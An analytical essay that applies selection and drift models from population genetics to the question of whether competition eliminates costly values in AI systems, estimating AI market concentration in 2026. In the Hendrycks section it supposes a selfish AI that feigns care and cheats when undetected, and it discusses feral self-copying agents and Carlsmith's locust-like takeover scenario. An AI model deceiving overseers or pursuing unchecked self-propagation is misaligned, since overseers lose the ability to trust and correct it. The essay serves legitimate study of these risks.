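# How strong a cost must be for competitive selection to eliminate it

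## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Competitive selection is the process by which some members of a population increase their share of it because they grow faster, survive longer or leave more copies than others. Biologists study it in genes and economists in firms. In a smaller literature, mostly about artificial intelligence and the distant future, writers apply it to values and ask what many rounds of competition do to an agent that cares about something besides winning. Worries about such competition go back at least to 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. The modern worry is as much about people's values as about people themselves. Honesty, leisure and concern for the weak use up resources or rule out some profitable actions, so a competitor without them should have at least a slight advantage.

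Writers disagree about the effect of that edge. Some hold that competition, given time, eliminates every value that carries any cost. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the process in which decision-makers under intense competition, who cut corners on safety to gain performance, do the same with any other human value that gets in the way. Others hold that a small enough cost makes no difference, because luck or unrelated advantages will outweigh it, or the contest will end before it matters.

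The direction of selection is easier to establish than its strength. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on which values would come to dominate space-faring civilisations, treats it as trivially true that expansion-minded values gain ground, other things being equal, but leaves open how strong the effect is. One commenter on the essay guessed that the pressure within present-day civilisation is fairly weak, because strong selection seems to need many diverse agents competing over a long period, with the successful ones gaining influence.

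### Hendrycks's argument and two meanings of "selfish"

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the best-known Darwinian case for pessimism in 2023. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants leave more copies than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy what succeeds. Hendrycks infers that selection will tend to favour selfish AIs, as it usually has among animals. Suppose one company gives its AI agent the rule "never break the law", and a rival tells its agent to risk breaking the law whenever the likely fine is smaller than the profit. The rival's agent has every option the strict one has and a few more, and other companies will copy whichever earns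 more.

Hendrycks applies the reasoning most strongly to AIs that can edit their own values. Those that come to value their own propagation above everything else should displace the rest, until competition has gradually eliminated every other value. This is nearly the claim that selection eliminates anything that carries a cost, however small. But Hendrycks also grants that meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't determine how intense selection will be. That depends on how fast AIs adapt, how much they vary and how hard firms and states compete.

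"Selfish" can describe a behaviour's effect on reproduction or the motive behind it. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it raises another's reproductive success while lowering the actor's own, whatever the motive. Caring about others is a motive, and it may or may not reduce the carer's reproduction. A mother who loves her child spreads her own genes by caring about the child. A babysitter who works long hours purely for the money may help a stranger's baby grow up and have fewer children of her own as a result. Biologists would count that as altruism, though she cares only about the pay. Selection works against biological altruism more or less by definition, unless the benefits go to relatives or to a group of fellow altruists. It works against caring only where caring reduces the number of copies of the individual who cares. If people prefer to keep and copy AIs that show concern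 for them, caring could increase that number.

A defender of Hendrycks can answer that a selfish AI will imitate a caring one whenever that is useful, and cheat when it can get away with it. Such an AI would need patience, an understanding of its own situation and skill at deception, and developers might eliminate it before it had all three. But suppose it succeeds. If cheating undetected raises growth by 5% that round, and a chance to do so comes once in fifty rounds, a caring AI that never cheats gives up about 0.1% a round on average. Hendrycks's argument does not establish whether a 0.1% disadvantage is enough for selection to eliminate the caring AI.

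The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise a different objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. Domestic animals also meet Lewontin's conditions, but human breeders decide which of them reproduce. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often killed those that attacked people. Others successfully bred dogs for aggression. So competition among AI systems, even ruthless market competition, need not favour selfishness as long as developers and customers choose among them. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral", meaning those that copy themselves and compete without human supervision. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry again calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, whether biological or digital.

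The two sides therefore agree on the mechanism but disagree about what it favors. Domestication helps a value that the breeders want, but it does much less for one that they neither want nor notice and that makes the animal slightly more expensive to feed.

### Carlsmith's talk and the strategy-stealing assumption

In Hendrycks's scenario, giving an AI good values is a separate problem from keeping it competitive once it has them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the two in *Can Goodness Compete?*, a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra expense of making an AI pursue the goal its makers intend. Part of that expense comes from instilling the goal. Goodness is harder to measure than clicks, so a developer who wants goodness may have to spend more on training and checking. Even if research eliminated this expense, the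 goal itself could still put the AI at a disadvantage. For example, an AI that refuses to lie gives up whatever it would have gained by lying. Carlsmith thinks this problem would remain even after a complete technical solution to alignment.

The main reason to doubt that content matters is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano proposed as a rough working premise in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with comparable resources can do something equivalent and end up with about as much influence, to use as they later see fit. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Now split the humans into 99 groups that each match the AI in resources and skill. No group has any reason to do worse than the AI, so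 all hundred competitors should finish with equal influence, and humans together keep 99% of the total.

Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a utilitarian who competes against a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal. Both fight, trade and expand in the same way. They differ only at the end, when one turns its resources into happiness and the other into paperclips, so neither goal is a disadvantage during the contest.

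Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust-like" value system, which wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up a whole galaxy made the trip to the next one 1% faster, the paperclip maximiser would hold back because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, while the locust would burn it and get ahead. No one can bargain with the locust either, because it likes the burning for its own sake and has nothing to gain from restraint. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, each side would prefer that both spend less, so an agreement could leave both better off. As a remedy, Carlsmith considers preventing such agents from arising or growing, but he finds the amount of central control this might take frightening.

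Less exotic values can break the assumption too. Carlsmith mentions moral prohibitions, the need to protect frail biological humans, the effort of keeping one's own values from drifting, and the habit of stopping to reflect. Christiano lists eleven ways for strategy-stealing to fail, including scruples about how to acquire resources and spending on other things. If the AI with 1% of the world puts everything into future influence while humans put in a tenth of what they have, he would not be surprised to see the AI end up with 10%. He regards that as a one-time advantage, which differs from a handicap that recurs every round. He concludes that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to act on, and adds that a large majority need not copy a dangerous minority when it can stop it.

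Carlsmith is more worried, though some of his answers to the audience limit his case. He conceded that the locust is a slightly unfair example, because he could search all possible value systems for one that beats good values, while real competition may never produce it. He also doubted that competitiveness is a single scale, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. When a listener remarked that the first locusts to appear would be only half-locusts, he replied that there would still be a gradient towards the full version, but he did not estimate how steep it is.

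### Value overhead, cost, round and lean rival

*Value overhead* is the resources or performance that an agent or firm gives up because of what it values. Part of it is the memory, computing time and staff needed to store and consult the values, and the delay while someone checks a plan against a principle. The rest is what the agent or firm loses by passing up profitable actions, such as telling a lie, serving a customer it turns away, or reinvesting a surplus it spends on welfare.

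One of these two parts can be large while the other is small. A complex set of values takes more room to write down than a simple one, but the length of the description is a poor guide to how much business the values drive away. "Never deceive anyone" fits on one line and could drive away a lot of business, while an intricate taste in music might drive away almost none.

A *round* is one cycle in which competitors gain or lose share, such as a generation, a model release or a budget year. An agent's *lean rival* is a competitor identical to it except that it lacks the value overhead. The *cost*, written *s*, is the fraction by which the agent's growth factor per round falls short of the lean rival's. If the lean rival grows by a factor of 1.20 in a round and the agent grows by a factor of 1.188, *s* is 0.01, or 1%.

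Overhead and cost can differ greatly. A firm that would grow by 20% a year if it reinvested its whole surplus grows by 19.8% if it spends 1% of that surplus on something it values, so its cost is about 0.17% a year. But in a market where the best bid wins the whole contract, a 1% shortfall in performance could lose a firm everything at stake in that round. The length of the round also matters, because a cost of 1% per monthly release compounds to more than 11% over a year.

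The lean rival works like the control group in an experiment. Actual competitors differ in many ways, including management, talent and starting capital, and a firm may never meet a rival that is identical except that it lacks one scruple. Carlsmith similarly stipulates that the locusts he imagines have the full power of superintelligence behind them, so that good agents cannot count on being cleverer.

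### What a cost does over many rounds

Let the agent with the overhead have size *A* and its lean rival size *B*. In one round the rival grows to *gB*, where *g* is its growth factor, and the agent grows to (1 − *s*)*gA*. Divide one by the other and *g* cancels. The odds *A*/*B* have shrunk by the factor (1 − *s*), whether the market as a whole is booming or contracting. If the cost stays the same, then after *t* rounds:

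odds after *t* rounds = starting odds × (1 − *s*)^*t*

With a cost of 1% per round, an agent keeps 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its original odds after a hundred rounds. If it and its rival each started with half of the market, it would then hold about 27%. After a thousand rounds, the odds against it would be roughly 23,000 to 1.

| Cost per round | Odds left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
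|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because, for small costs, the result depends almost entirely on the product of *s* and *t*. When the product is 1, about 37% of the odds remain. The cost has almost no effect when the product is far below 1, and the agent is almost eliminated when it is far above 1.

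Both camps can find support in this formula. Any fixed cost above zero drives the odds towards zero if the rounds continue forever, but over any finite number of rounds, a small enough cost leaves the odds almost unchanged. The claim that any cost is fatal therefore requires four assumptions beyond selection itself.

- The population is unlimited. Among a finite number of competitors chance also moves the shares, and it outweighs selection when the cost is below a threshold that depends on the size of the population.
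- The rounds are unlimited. A contest that ends leaves the survivors with whatever shares they have by then, which is why the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman, both of whom *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* cites, could draw such different lessons from a race to colonise space.
- Conditions stay constant. If a cost starts at 1% and halves every round, the agent keeps about 98% of its original odds even over infinitely many rounds.
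- The value brings no offsetting benefit. If it also raises growth by a proportion *b*, the odds change each round by the factor (1 − *s*)(1 + *b*), and a benefit of just over 1% cancels a cost of 1%.

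## Chance in a finite population

An agent's odds shrink by exactly the factor (1 − *s*) each round only in an infinite population. In a finite population, shares also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. For example, a firm may lose its best engineer, or a raindrop may wash one bacterium off a leaf and miss its neighbour. Population geneticists call these changes *random drift*.

The usual way to describe chance in a finite population is the Wright–Fisher model, from the 1930s. In each round, *N* newcomers replace the population's *N* members. Each newcomer copies a randomly chosen member of the old population, with a slight bias against members that carry a cost. Suppose half of the members have a value overhead with a cost of 0.1%. Selection then lowers their share by an average of 0.025 percentage points in the next round. With 1,000 members, chance typically moves the share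 up or down by 1.6 points, over sixty times as much.

Selection can still eliminate a costly variant because it pushes in the same direction every round, while the effect of chance keeps reversing. But selection stops if chance leaves all members with the same type. Good and Desai (2014), in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*, therefore compare two lengths of time. Selection removes a costly variant over roughly 1/*s* rounds. Random drift alone takes a number of rounds proportional to *N* before the whole population descends from a single member. If 1/*s* is much longer, drift leaves only one type before selection has had much effect. If it is much shorter, the costly variant disappears before drift can make it much more common. The crossover is at a cost of roughly 1/*N*, called the *drift threshold*. In a population of about a thousand, the threshold is a cost of about 0.1%.

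### The probability of fixation

*Fixation* is the point at which one variant has replaced all others. The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out how likely it is from any starting share. For haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene as bacteria do, a variant with cost *s* and starting share *p* has this chance of taking over:

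probability of fixation = (e^(2*Nsp*) − 1) / (e^(2*Ns*) − 1)

Suppose a costly type and its lean rival each start with half of the population, and the cost is 0.1%. The costly type takes over 49.9% of the time in a population of five, 27% of the time in a population of 1,000, and about one time in 22,000 in a population of 10,000.

A new variant usually starts with a single member, so *p* is 1/*N*. Its chance of fixation is then about 2*s*/(e^(2*Ns*) − 1), while a variant that costs nothing has a chance of 1/*N*. If both kinds arise equally often, the costly kind becomes fixed at this rate relative to the free kind:

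relative rate of fixation = 2*Ns* / (e^(2*Ns*) − 1)

| Cost per round | *N* = 5 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.31 | 4 × 10^−8 | practically none |
| 0.1% | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 4 × 10^−8 |
| 0.01% | 0.9995 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

With five competitors, a cost of 0.1% barely matters. With 1,000, it prevents about two thirds of the fixations that would otherwise happen, and with 10,000 it prevents practically all of them. A tenfold increase in the population or the cost is therefore enough to turn a tolerated cost into one that prevents practically all fixations. Even when the relative rate is near 1, success can be unlikely, since a new variant with no cost has only a one in a thousand chance of taking over a population of 1,000.

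The factor of 2 before *Ns* comes from the haploid Wright–Fisher model. In the Moran model, which is also standard, one member dies and one is born at each step. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, explain that random drift per generation is twice as strong in this model, while selection has the same effect, so 2*Ns* becomes *Ns*. Kimura's formula for diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene, contains 4*Ns*. For a cost of 0.1% and a population of 1,000, the relative rate is 0.58 in the Moran model, 0.31 in the haploid Wright–Fisher model and 0.07 in Kimura's diploid case. *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (2013) gives substitutions for converting results from one model to another.

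For populations that replace a fraction ρ of their members at each step, Alexandre and colleagues derive an exponent of 2*Ns*/(2 − ρ), which ranges from the Moran value to the Wright–Fisher value. The same correction appears in the *effective population size*, *N*_e, the size of a Wright–Fisher population with as much random drift as the real one. A Moran population of 1,000 has an *N*_e of 500, and replacing *N* with *N*_e makes the two haploid models agree. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) puts *N*_e at about 10,000 for some vertebrates and nearly a billion for some bacteria, almost always below the actual head count. The head count may be even more misleading for AI, where many running copies can share one design. The formulas also assume that chance affects each member independently, which would not be true of a shock common to all copies.

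### Ohta's nearly neutral theory

Kimura proposed in 1968 that most evolutionary changes in DNA are neutral and spread by random drift. Tomoko Ohta extended the idea in 1973 to slightly harmful mutations. Under her *nearly neutral theory*, whether such a mutation spreads depends on both its cost and *N*_e, so the same mutation can spread in a small population but be eliminated in a large one.

Ohta told Sridhar in *Revisiting Ohta 1973* (2020) that population geneticists at a meeting in France had objected that genes would deteriorate and that such small selection coefficients could not operate. The fixation formula resolves the second objection, because a cost of one in a million has a large effect when *N*_e is a hundred million. The worry about deterioration is more serious, since small harms that become fixed one after another will add up. Ohta replied that in RNA molecules, a later mutation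 can compensate for an earlier one and restore the molecule's shape.

*A Theoretical Lower Bound for Selection on the Expression Levels of Proteins* (Price and Arkin, 2016) gives an example of costs near the threshold in a living cell. A microbe that makes more of one protein has less capacity left to make others, but it gets more of that protein's benefit. At the best level the two effects balance, so a small departure from it costs very little. The paper puts the minimum cost at about ε²*P*, where *P* is the protein's share of all protein in the cell and ε is the proportional change in its amount.

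For a protein that makes up one ten-thousandth of the total, Price and Arkin estimate that a 1% change has a cost of between one and three parts in a hundred million, and conclude that the change would be effectively neutral if *N*_e is below ten million. Doubling or halving the same protein has a cost of at least 0.2*P*, or two parts in 100,000. Selection should eliminate such a change in yeast and bacteria, which have an *N*_e of one to ten million. For scarcer proteins, the cost is closer to the threshold. The lower bound on the cost of doubling a protein at five parts per million is one part in a million, for which the haploid formula gives a relative rate of 0.31 if *N*_e is one million. In one of Price and Arkin's models, the cost is 2.5 parts in a million, which lowers the rate to about 0.03.

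The biologist Andreas Wagner calculated a much higher cost for small changes because he treated extra protein as pure waste. On that assumption, a 1% increase costs ε*P*, a hundred times Price and Arkin's minimum. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, still report Wagner's result that selection in yeast can act on a change of more than 2% in the amount of a typical protein. Price and Arkin object that Wagner left out the benefit of the extra protein, but they accept the higher cost for proteins that work only in fixed proportion to a partner, because any surplus of those is useless.

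The same difference matters for value overhead. Suppose a firm's best level of spending on safety checks is 1% of its budget, and its values lead it to spend a tenth more. If the additional checks still catch some expensive mistakes, the cost may follow the squared rule and come to about 0.01%, but if they catch nothing, it is 0.1%. In a population of 1,000, the relative rate is 0.90 at the lower cost and 0.31 at the higher one.

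### How well the theory fits the data

No one can measure such small costs directly. According to Price and Arkin, the growth experiments they discuss detect differences of about 1% at best. But biologists can make *N*_e small enough that larger costs also fall below the threshold. In mutation-accumulation experiments, they start with genetically identical lines and let only one or two individuals reproduce in each generation. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* estimates that selection cannot remove individual mutations with effects below 25% under these conditions. Growth rate and other components of fitness decline slowly in many species as harmful mutations accumulate.

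The evidence for smaller costs comes from DNA. *Assessing the Evolutionary Impact of Amino Acid Mutations in the Human Genome* (2008) used 47,576 variable sites in the genes of 35 people to infer how harmful new mutations are. It estimated that 27–29% of the mutations that alter a protein change fitness by less than 0.01%, and that another 30–42% reduce it by between 0.01% and 1%. A cost of 0.01% is the drift threshold for an *N*_e of 10,000, so a large share of these mutations is either below the threshold for a small vertebrate population or up to 100 times above it. Ohta's theory depends on there being many such mutations, because population size would hardly matter if every mutation were either harmless or disastrous.

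The theory also predicts that smaller populations carry more slightly harmful variants. *Intra-species differences in population size shape life history and genome evolution* (2020) tested this by comparing three populations of turquoise killifish. The population from the driest region, which has a smaller *N*_e than the other two, had more new variants that were slightly harmful. A simulation of the populations' history reproduced the pattern.

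Predictions for individual mutations are less reliable near the threshold. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* (2024) compared predicted effects with estimates from living populations, including horses, cattle, goats, sheep and green monkeys. In those populations, 92% to 97% of the mutations predicted to be harmful were harmful, but only 36% to 63% of those predicted to be nearly neutral were nearly neutral.

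Other processes can hide the effect of population size. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* (2019) attributes the absence of the expected pattern in birds to a copying bias that favours two of the four DNA letters regardless of their usefulness. A harmful mutation can also spread because it is near a beneficial one on the chromosome. Good and Desai calculate that when beneficial mutations become fixed often enough, as they can in larger populations, the threshold is no longer determined by 1/*N*. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022), some geneticists attribute most fixations to nearby beneficial mutations, but this would lower *N*_e and further weaken selection against slightly harmful variants. The evidence therefore supports the existence of a drift threshold better than it supports any exact figure, especially in large populations.

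### Many small costs or one large one

When a complex value has many parts, the formula gives very different results depending on whether competitors can lose those parts separately. Suppose a value has a thousand parts that each cost 0.01%, or about 10% together, in a population of 1,000. If competitors can lose the parts separately, each part has a relative rate of fixation of 0.90, so selection barely affects it. If they can only keep or drop all thousand together, 2*Ns* is about 200, and the whole value has practically no chance against a rival without it.

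Between these extremes, the result depends on how many values are grouped together. Groups of ten reduce growth by 0.1% and have a relative rate of 0.31, whereas groups of a hundred reduce it by 1% and have a relative rate of four in a hundred million. The grouping depends on how competitors actually differ, which need not match how a philosopher would list their values. If a company can delete one line from an AI's written principles and leave the rest alone, selection acts on that line separately. If a rival trains a new model without any of the principles, selection acts on all of them together. Even where values can disappear one at a time, two competitors that happen to differ in a hundred of them differ by 1% in growth.

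Schavemaker and Lynch compare the energy cost of cell parts with 1/*N*_e. They find that one more amino acid in a protein of the flagellum, the tail many microbes swim with, may add too little cost for selection to eliminate it, depending on how many copies of the protein the cell makes. The complete flagellum usually takes between 0.1% and 40% of the energy the cell uses to build itself, so a microbe that gains nothing from swimming should lose it. Microbes keep flagella where the benefit of swimming outweighs the cost.

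A nearly neutral value can still be lost. Suppose that competitors lose each of the thousand values as often as they regain it, and that each value changes independently of the others. The haploid formula then implies that a population of 1,000 will hold any given value about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for a value that has no cost. It would typically hold about 450 of the thousand values, at a combined cost of about 4.5%. If losses arise more often than recoveries, fewer will remain.

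Separate parts can also come to depend on one another. *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?* describes how small changes in gene regulation accumulate by chance, each too slight for selection to act on. When their combined effect becomes large, selection adjusts other genes to compensate, and removing the accumulated changes would then do harm. A scruple could become protected in the same way if a firm arranges its contracts, training and hiring around it. A competitor that dropped only the scruple would do worse, so the scruple would no longer carry a cost in the sense of a shortfall against a lean rival.

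### When everyone starts with the costly value

In the cases so far, the costly value was either newly introduced or already shared the population with a lean variant. If everyone holds the costly value at the start, selection cannot eliminate it until a lean variant arises, and most lean variants disappear soon after they arise.

The statistician Ronald Fisher analysed the problem in 1922. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (2022) explains that he treated the first few carriers of a new mutation separately from the rest of a very large population, because they are too rare to affect it. Each carrier leaves a random number of offspring, with an average of 1 + *s*. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare independent events, the first carrier has a 37% chance of leaving none, even with a small advantage. The line dies out only if the line of every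 offspring does, so its chance of survival, π, satisfies:

1 − π = e^(−(1 + *s*)π)

For small *s*, the solution is about 2*s*. A lean variant with a 1% advantage therefore succeeds about 2% of the time, and one with a 0.1% advantage about 0.2% of the time. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* (2019) checked the rule by introducing a single variant into a simulated population of 250,000 and repeating this 200,000 times for each value of *s*. The results were close to 2*s* when the advantage was small and fell below it as the advantage grew.

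Once a lean variant is common enough, it is unlikely to be lost by chance. With an advantage of 0.1%, a variant with 500 carriers has a 63% chance of lasting success in a large population. A population of 100 can never contain that many carriers, so the fate of a lean variant with this advantage depends largely on chance until it either takes over or dies out.

A new advantageous variant is more likely to be lost early when the number of offspring varies more between individuals. In *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) prove for a broad class of models that the variant's chance of taking over the population is about 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring. This variance is 1 in the Poisson case. If a few individuals leave most of the copies and the variance is 10, a variant with a 1% advantage takes over only 0.2% of the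 time.

How long the costly value lasts also depends on how often lean variants arise. If each of *N* members produces one with probability *U* per round, *NU* of them arise per round, and about 2*NUs* of those will eventually take over. If *N* is 10,000, *s* is 0.1% and *U* is one in 100,000, a lean variant arises every ten rounds on average, but a successful one arises only every 5,000 rounds. It then needs about 18,000 more rounds to replace the others, according to the approximation (2/*s*) ln *N* in *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*.

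Firms and AI developers can shorten both waits by removing a value deliberately and trying again after a failure. With a 0.2% chance each time, about 350 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. They can also introduce the change in many members at once. In the population of 10,000, a lean variant with an advantage of 0.1% has about a 0.2% chance of taking over if it starts in one member, but by Kimura's formula it has an 86% chance if a company introduces it in a tenth of the population at once.

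## How many independent competitors AI has

The formulas for random drift depend on the number of competitors, which for AI could be five or several million, depending on what counts as a competitor. A cost of 1% hardly affects a value's prospects among five competitors but practically rules the value out among ten thousand.

### What competes

Selection can act on a value only if competitors differ in it and the successful ones pass it on. At least five kinds of unit might meet both conditions.

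| Unit | Reproduction | Death | Can values differ between units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It grows, or others imitate it | It goes bankrupt, sells itself or gives up building models | Yes, since each developer chooses its own principles and training |
| Base model | A developer trains a successor with the same methods and data | The developer withdraws it | Yes between developers, less between one developer's models |
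| Fine-tuned variant | Someone uses it as the starting point for another model | No one runs it or builds on it | Yes, though a variant inherits much from its base model |
| Running copy | An operator starts another copy | The task ends or the operator stops it | Hardly, apart from instructions and stored notes |
| Autonomous agent | It pays for new copies of itself | It can no longer pay for computing power | Yes, if each agent keeps its own changes and passes them on |

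Fine-tuned variants, which developers make by training an existing model further, most resemble organisms with a family tree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and traced which descended from which. One base model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of the eighteen models made directly from it had descendants of their own. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions, licences and other recorded traits than models picked at random.

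Yet sibling models resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. Developers tend to make the same changes. About 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Documents describing a model's uses and risks were about half as long for derived models as for their parents. Laufer and colleagues did not measure the models' values, but the pattern matters for values too, because random drift can protect a slightly disadvantageous value from selection only if hundreds of developers aren't dropping it for the same reason.

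A million copies of a model count as one competitor because they all have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If an operator shuts down the half-million copies that did worst and starts new ones from the same file, the values in the population do not change. When the developer replaces the model, all the copies disappear together.

So the growth in AI use is weak evidence of how many independent competitors there are. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models from dozens of developers, agents sent 79% of all tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). The number of companies running models for its customers rose from 78 to 131. But many of those companies run the same models, and agents don't create new variants by calling a model more often.

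Copies of a model can become separate competitors if they keep separate notes or instructions. If operators copy the notes of their most profitable agent into every new one, selection acts on whatever the notes contain, including any scruples, even though the weights never change. An agent that also earned its own money and bought its own computing power would be a full competitor.

### Why the effective number is below the headcount

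Unequal success is one reason the effective population size can be smaller than the number of models. Suppose developers replace 1,000 models each year with 1,000 new ones, but build them from only fifty of the old ones, twenty from each. The average model leaves one descendant, and the variance in the number of descendants is 19. The effective population size is roughly the number of models divided by this variance, or about 53, which raises the drift threshold from 0.1% to 1.9%. This assumes that the developers' choice of the fifty depends on luck or on some quality unrelated to the value in question.

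The Hugging Face data give a rough estimate of the same effect. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings that share a parent. Two fine-tuned models picked at random therefore have the same parent about once in 152 times, the same rate as if they all came from 152 equally popular parents. The count pools several years, so 152 is not the *N*_e of any single round, but it is far below 191,072.

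Bottlenecks reduce the number further. The strength of random drift in a round is proportional to 1/*N*, so over several rounds one has to average 1/*N* and then invert the result, which gives the harmonic mean. For a population of 1,000, then 1,000, then 5:

*N*_e = 3 / (1/1,000 + 1/1,000 + 1/5) ≈ 15

The ordinary average is 668, but the one bad round has the largest effect. Something similar would happen if the makers of a thousand fine-tuned variants each moved to one of five new base models without repeating their earlier training. Values found only in the old variants would be lost, and all the new variants would get their values from the five base models.

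Concentration is a third reason not to rely on a simple count of competitors. If four firms hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the sum of their squared shares (the Herfindahl–Hirschman index) is 0.30. The inverse is 3.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms.

The index is only an analogy to *N*_e. It measures market shares at one moment, whereas *N*_e measures how far chance moves them between rounds. If the four firms kept the same shares for a century, the index would still be 3.3, even with no random drift. The two measures agree in the special case where each newcomer copies a firm at random, with a probability equal to that firm's market share. Two newcomers then copy the same firm 30% of the time.

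### The AI market in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of the largest frontier developers had at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The estimates range from the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at OpenAI to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The five amounts correspond to 4.5 equal competitors, out of a maximum of five because Epoch AI counted only five developers.

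Counting competitors by revenue gives a similar figure if smaller companies are included. In Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot*, Anthropic had 31.4% of worldwide revenue from language models in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had 29.0%, and no other company had more than 12.1%. This distribution of revenue is equivalent to about 4.8 competitors of equal size.

Other counts are lower. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put annualised revenue by August at $65 billion for Anthropic and over $40 billion for OpenAI, while every other company devoted to developing models was below $1 billion at its last report. Two firms with those revenues are equivalent to 1.9 firms of equal size. The comparison overstates Anthropic's relative size because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts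 only its own share. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Adding them as six equal firms raises the number only to about 2.3.

Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT's market share among consumers fell below 50% for the first time in June. If one firm has half of a market, the equivalent number is at most four, however many small rivals divide the rest.

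The AI market is most concentrated where businesses pay to connect their own software to a model. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of this spending at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%, which is as concentrated as a market with about 2.5 equal competitors. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Menlo Ventures is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

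Those two sets of shares also give a more direct estimate of *N*_e. In the Wright–Fisher model, the change in a share *p* over one round has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*_e. The squared changes for the three companies and for the remainder, which fell from 12% to 5%, add up to 0.043, and the values of *p*(1 − *p*) add up to 0.71. If chance alone had moved the shares, *N*_e would be about 16. This estimate is very rough because it uses a single year, and the changes were surely not pure luck. But when measuring selection on a particular scruple, a rival's better coding model also counts as chance, unless the scruple contributed to it.

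So 16 is probably a better guide than 2.5 for this market, counting each year as one round. The difference between the two shows how much the concentration measure can exaggerate random drift. With an *N*_e of 2.5, chance would typically move a firm with 40% of the market by 31 percentage points a year, but the largest gain, Anthropic's, was 15 points.

Which models appear to be winning also depends on the measure. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of November 2026, but closed models still took nearly three quarters of the money. Spending is the better measure of reproductive success if revenue pays for the next generation of models, though usage may be better if a design spreads by being downloaded and modified.

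The leading companies are also not fully independent. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and commitments of at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing power (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). All three resell Anthropic's models, and Google also competes with Anthropic. Counterpoint Research lists Microsoft as a separate competitor with 7.2% of revenue. Under the extreme assumption that all of that revenue came from reselling Anthropic's models, the worldwide figure would drop from 4.8 to just under 4.

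### Thresholds for developers and for a population of agents

| What one counts | Effective number | Drift threshold | Relative rate of fixation at a cost of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending, by developer | 2.5 | 40% | 0.98 |
| Computing power of five developers | 4.5 | 22% | 0.96 |
| Worldwide revenue, by developer | 4.8 | 21% | 0.95 |
| One year's changes in business spending | 16 | 6% | 0.85 |
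| Parents of fine-tuned models | 152 | 0.7% | 0.15 |
| A million separately varying agents | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | practically none |

The highest thresholds need some caution, because the formula assumes small costs and the first three effective numbers are only market measures. But even at an *N*_e of 16, a cost of 1% a year makes little difference to which developer's values prevail. With so few competitors, though, even a value with no cost can disappear because the only company that held it made a bad investment in chips.

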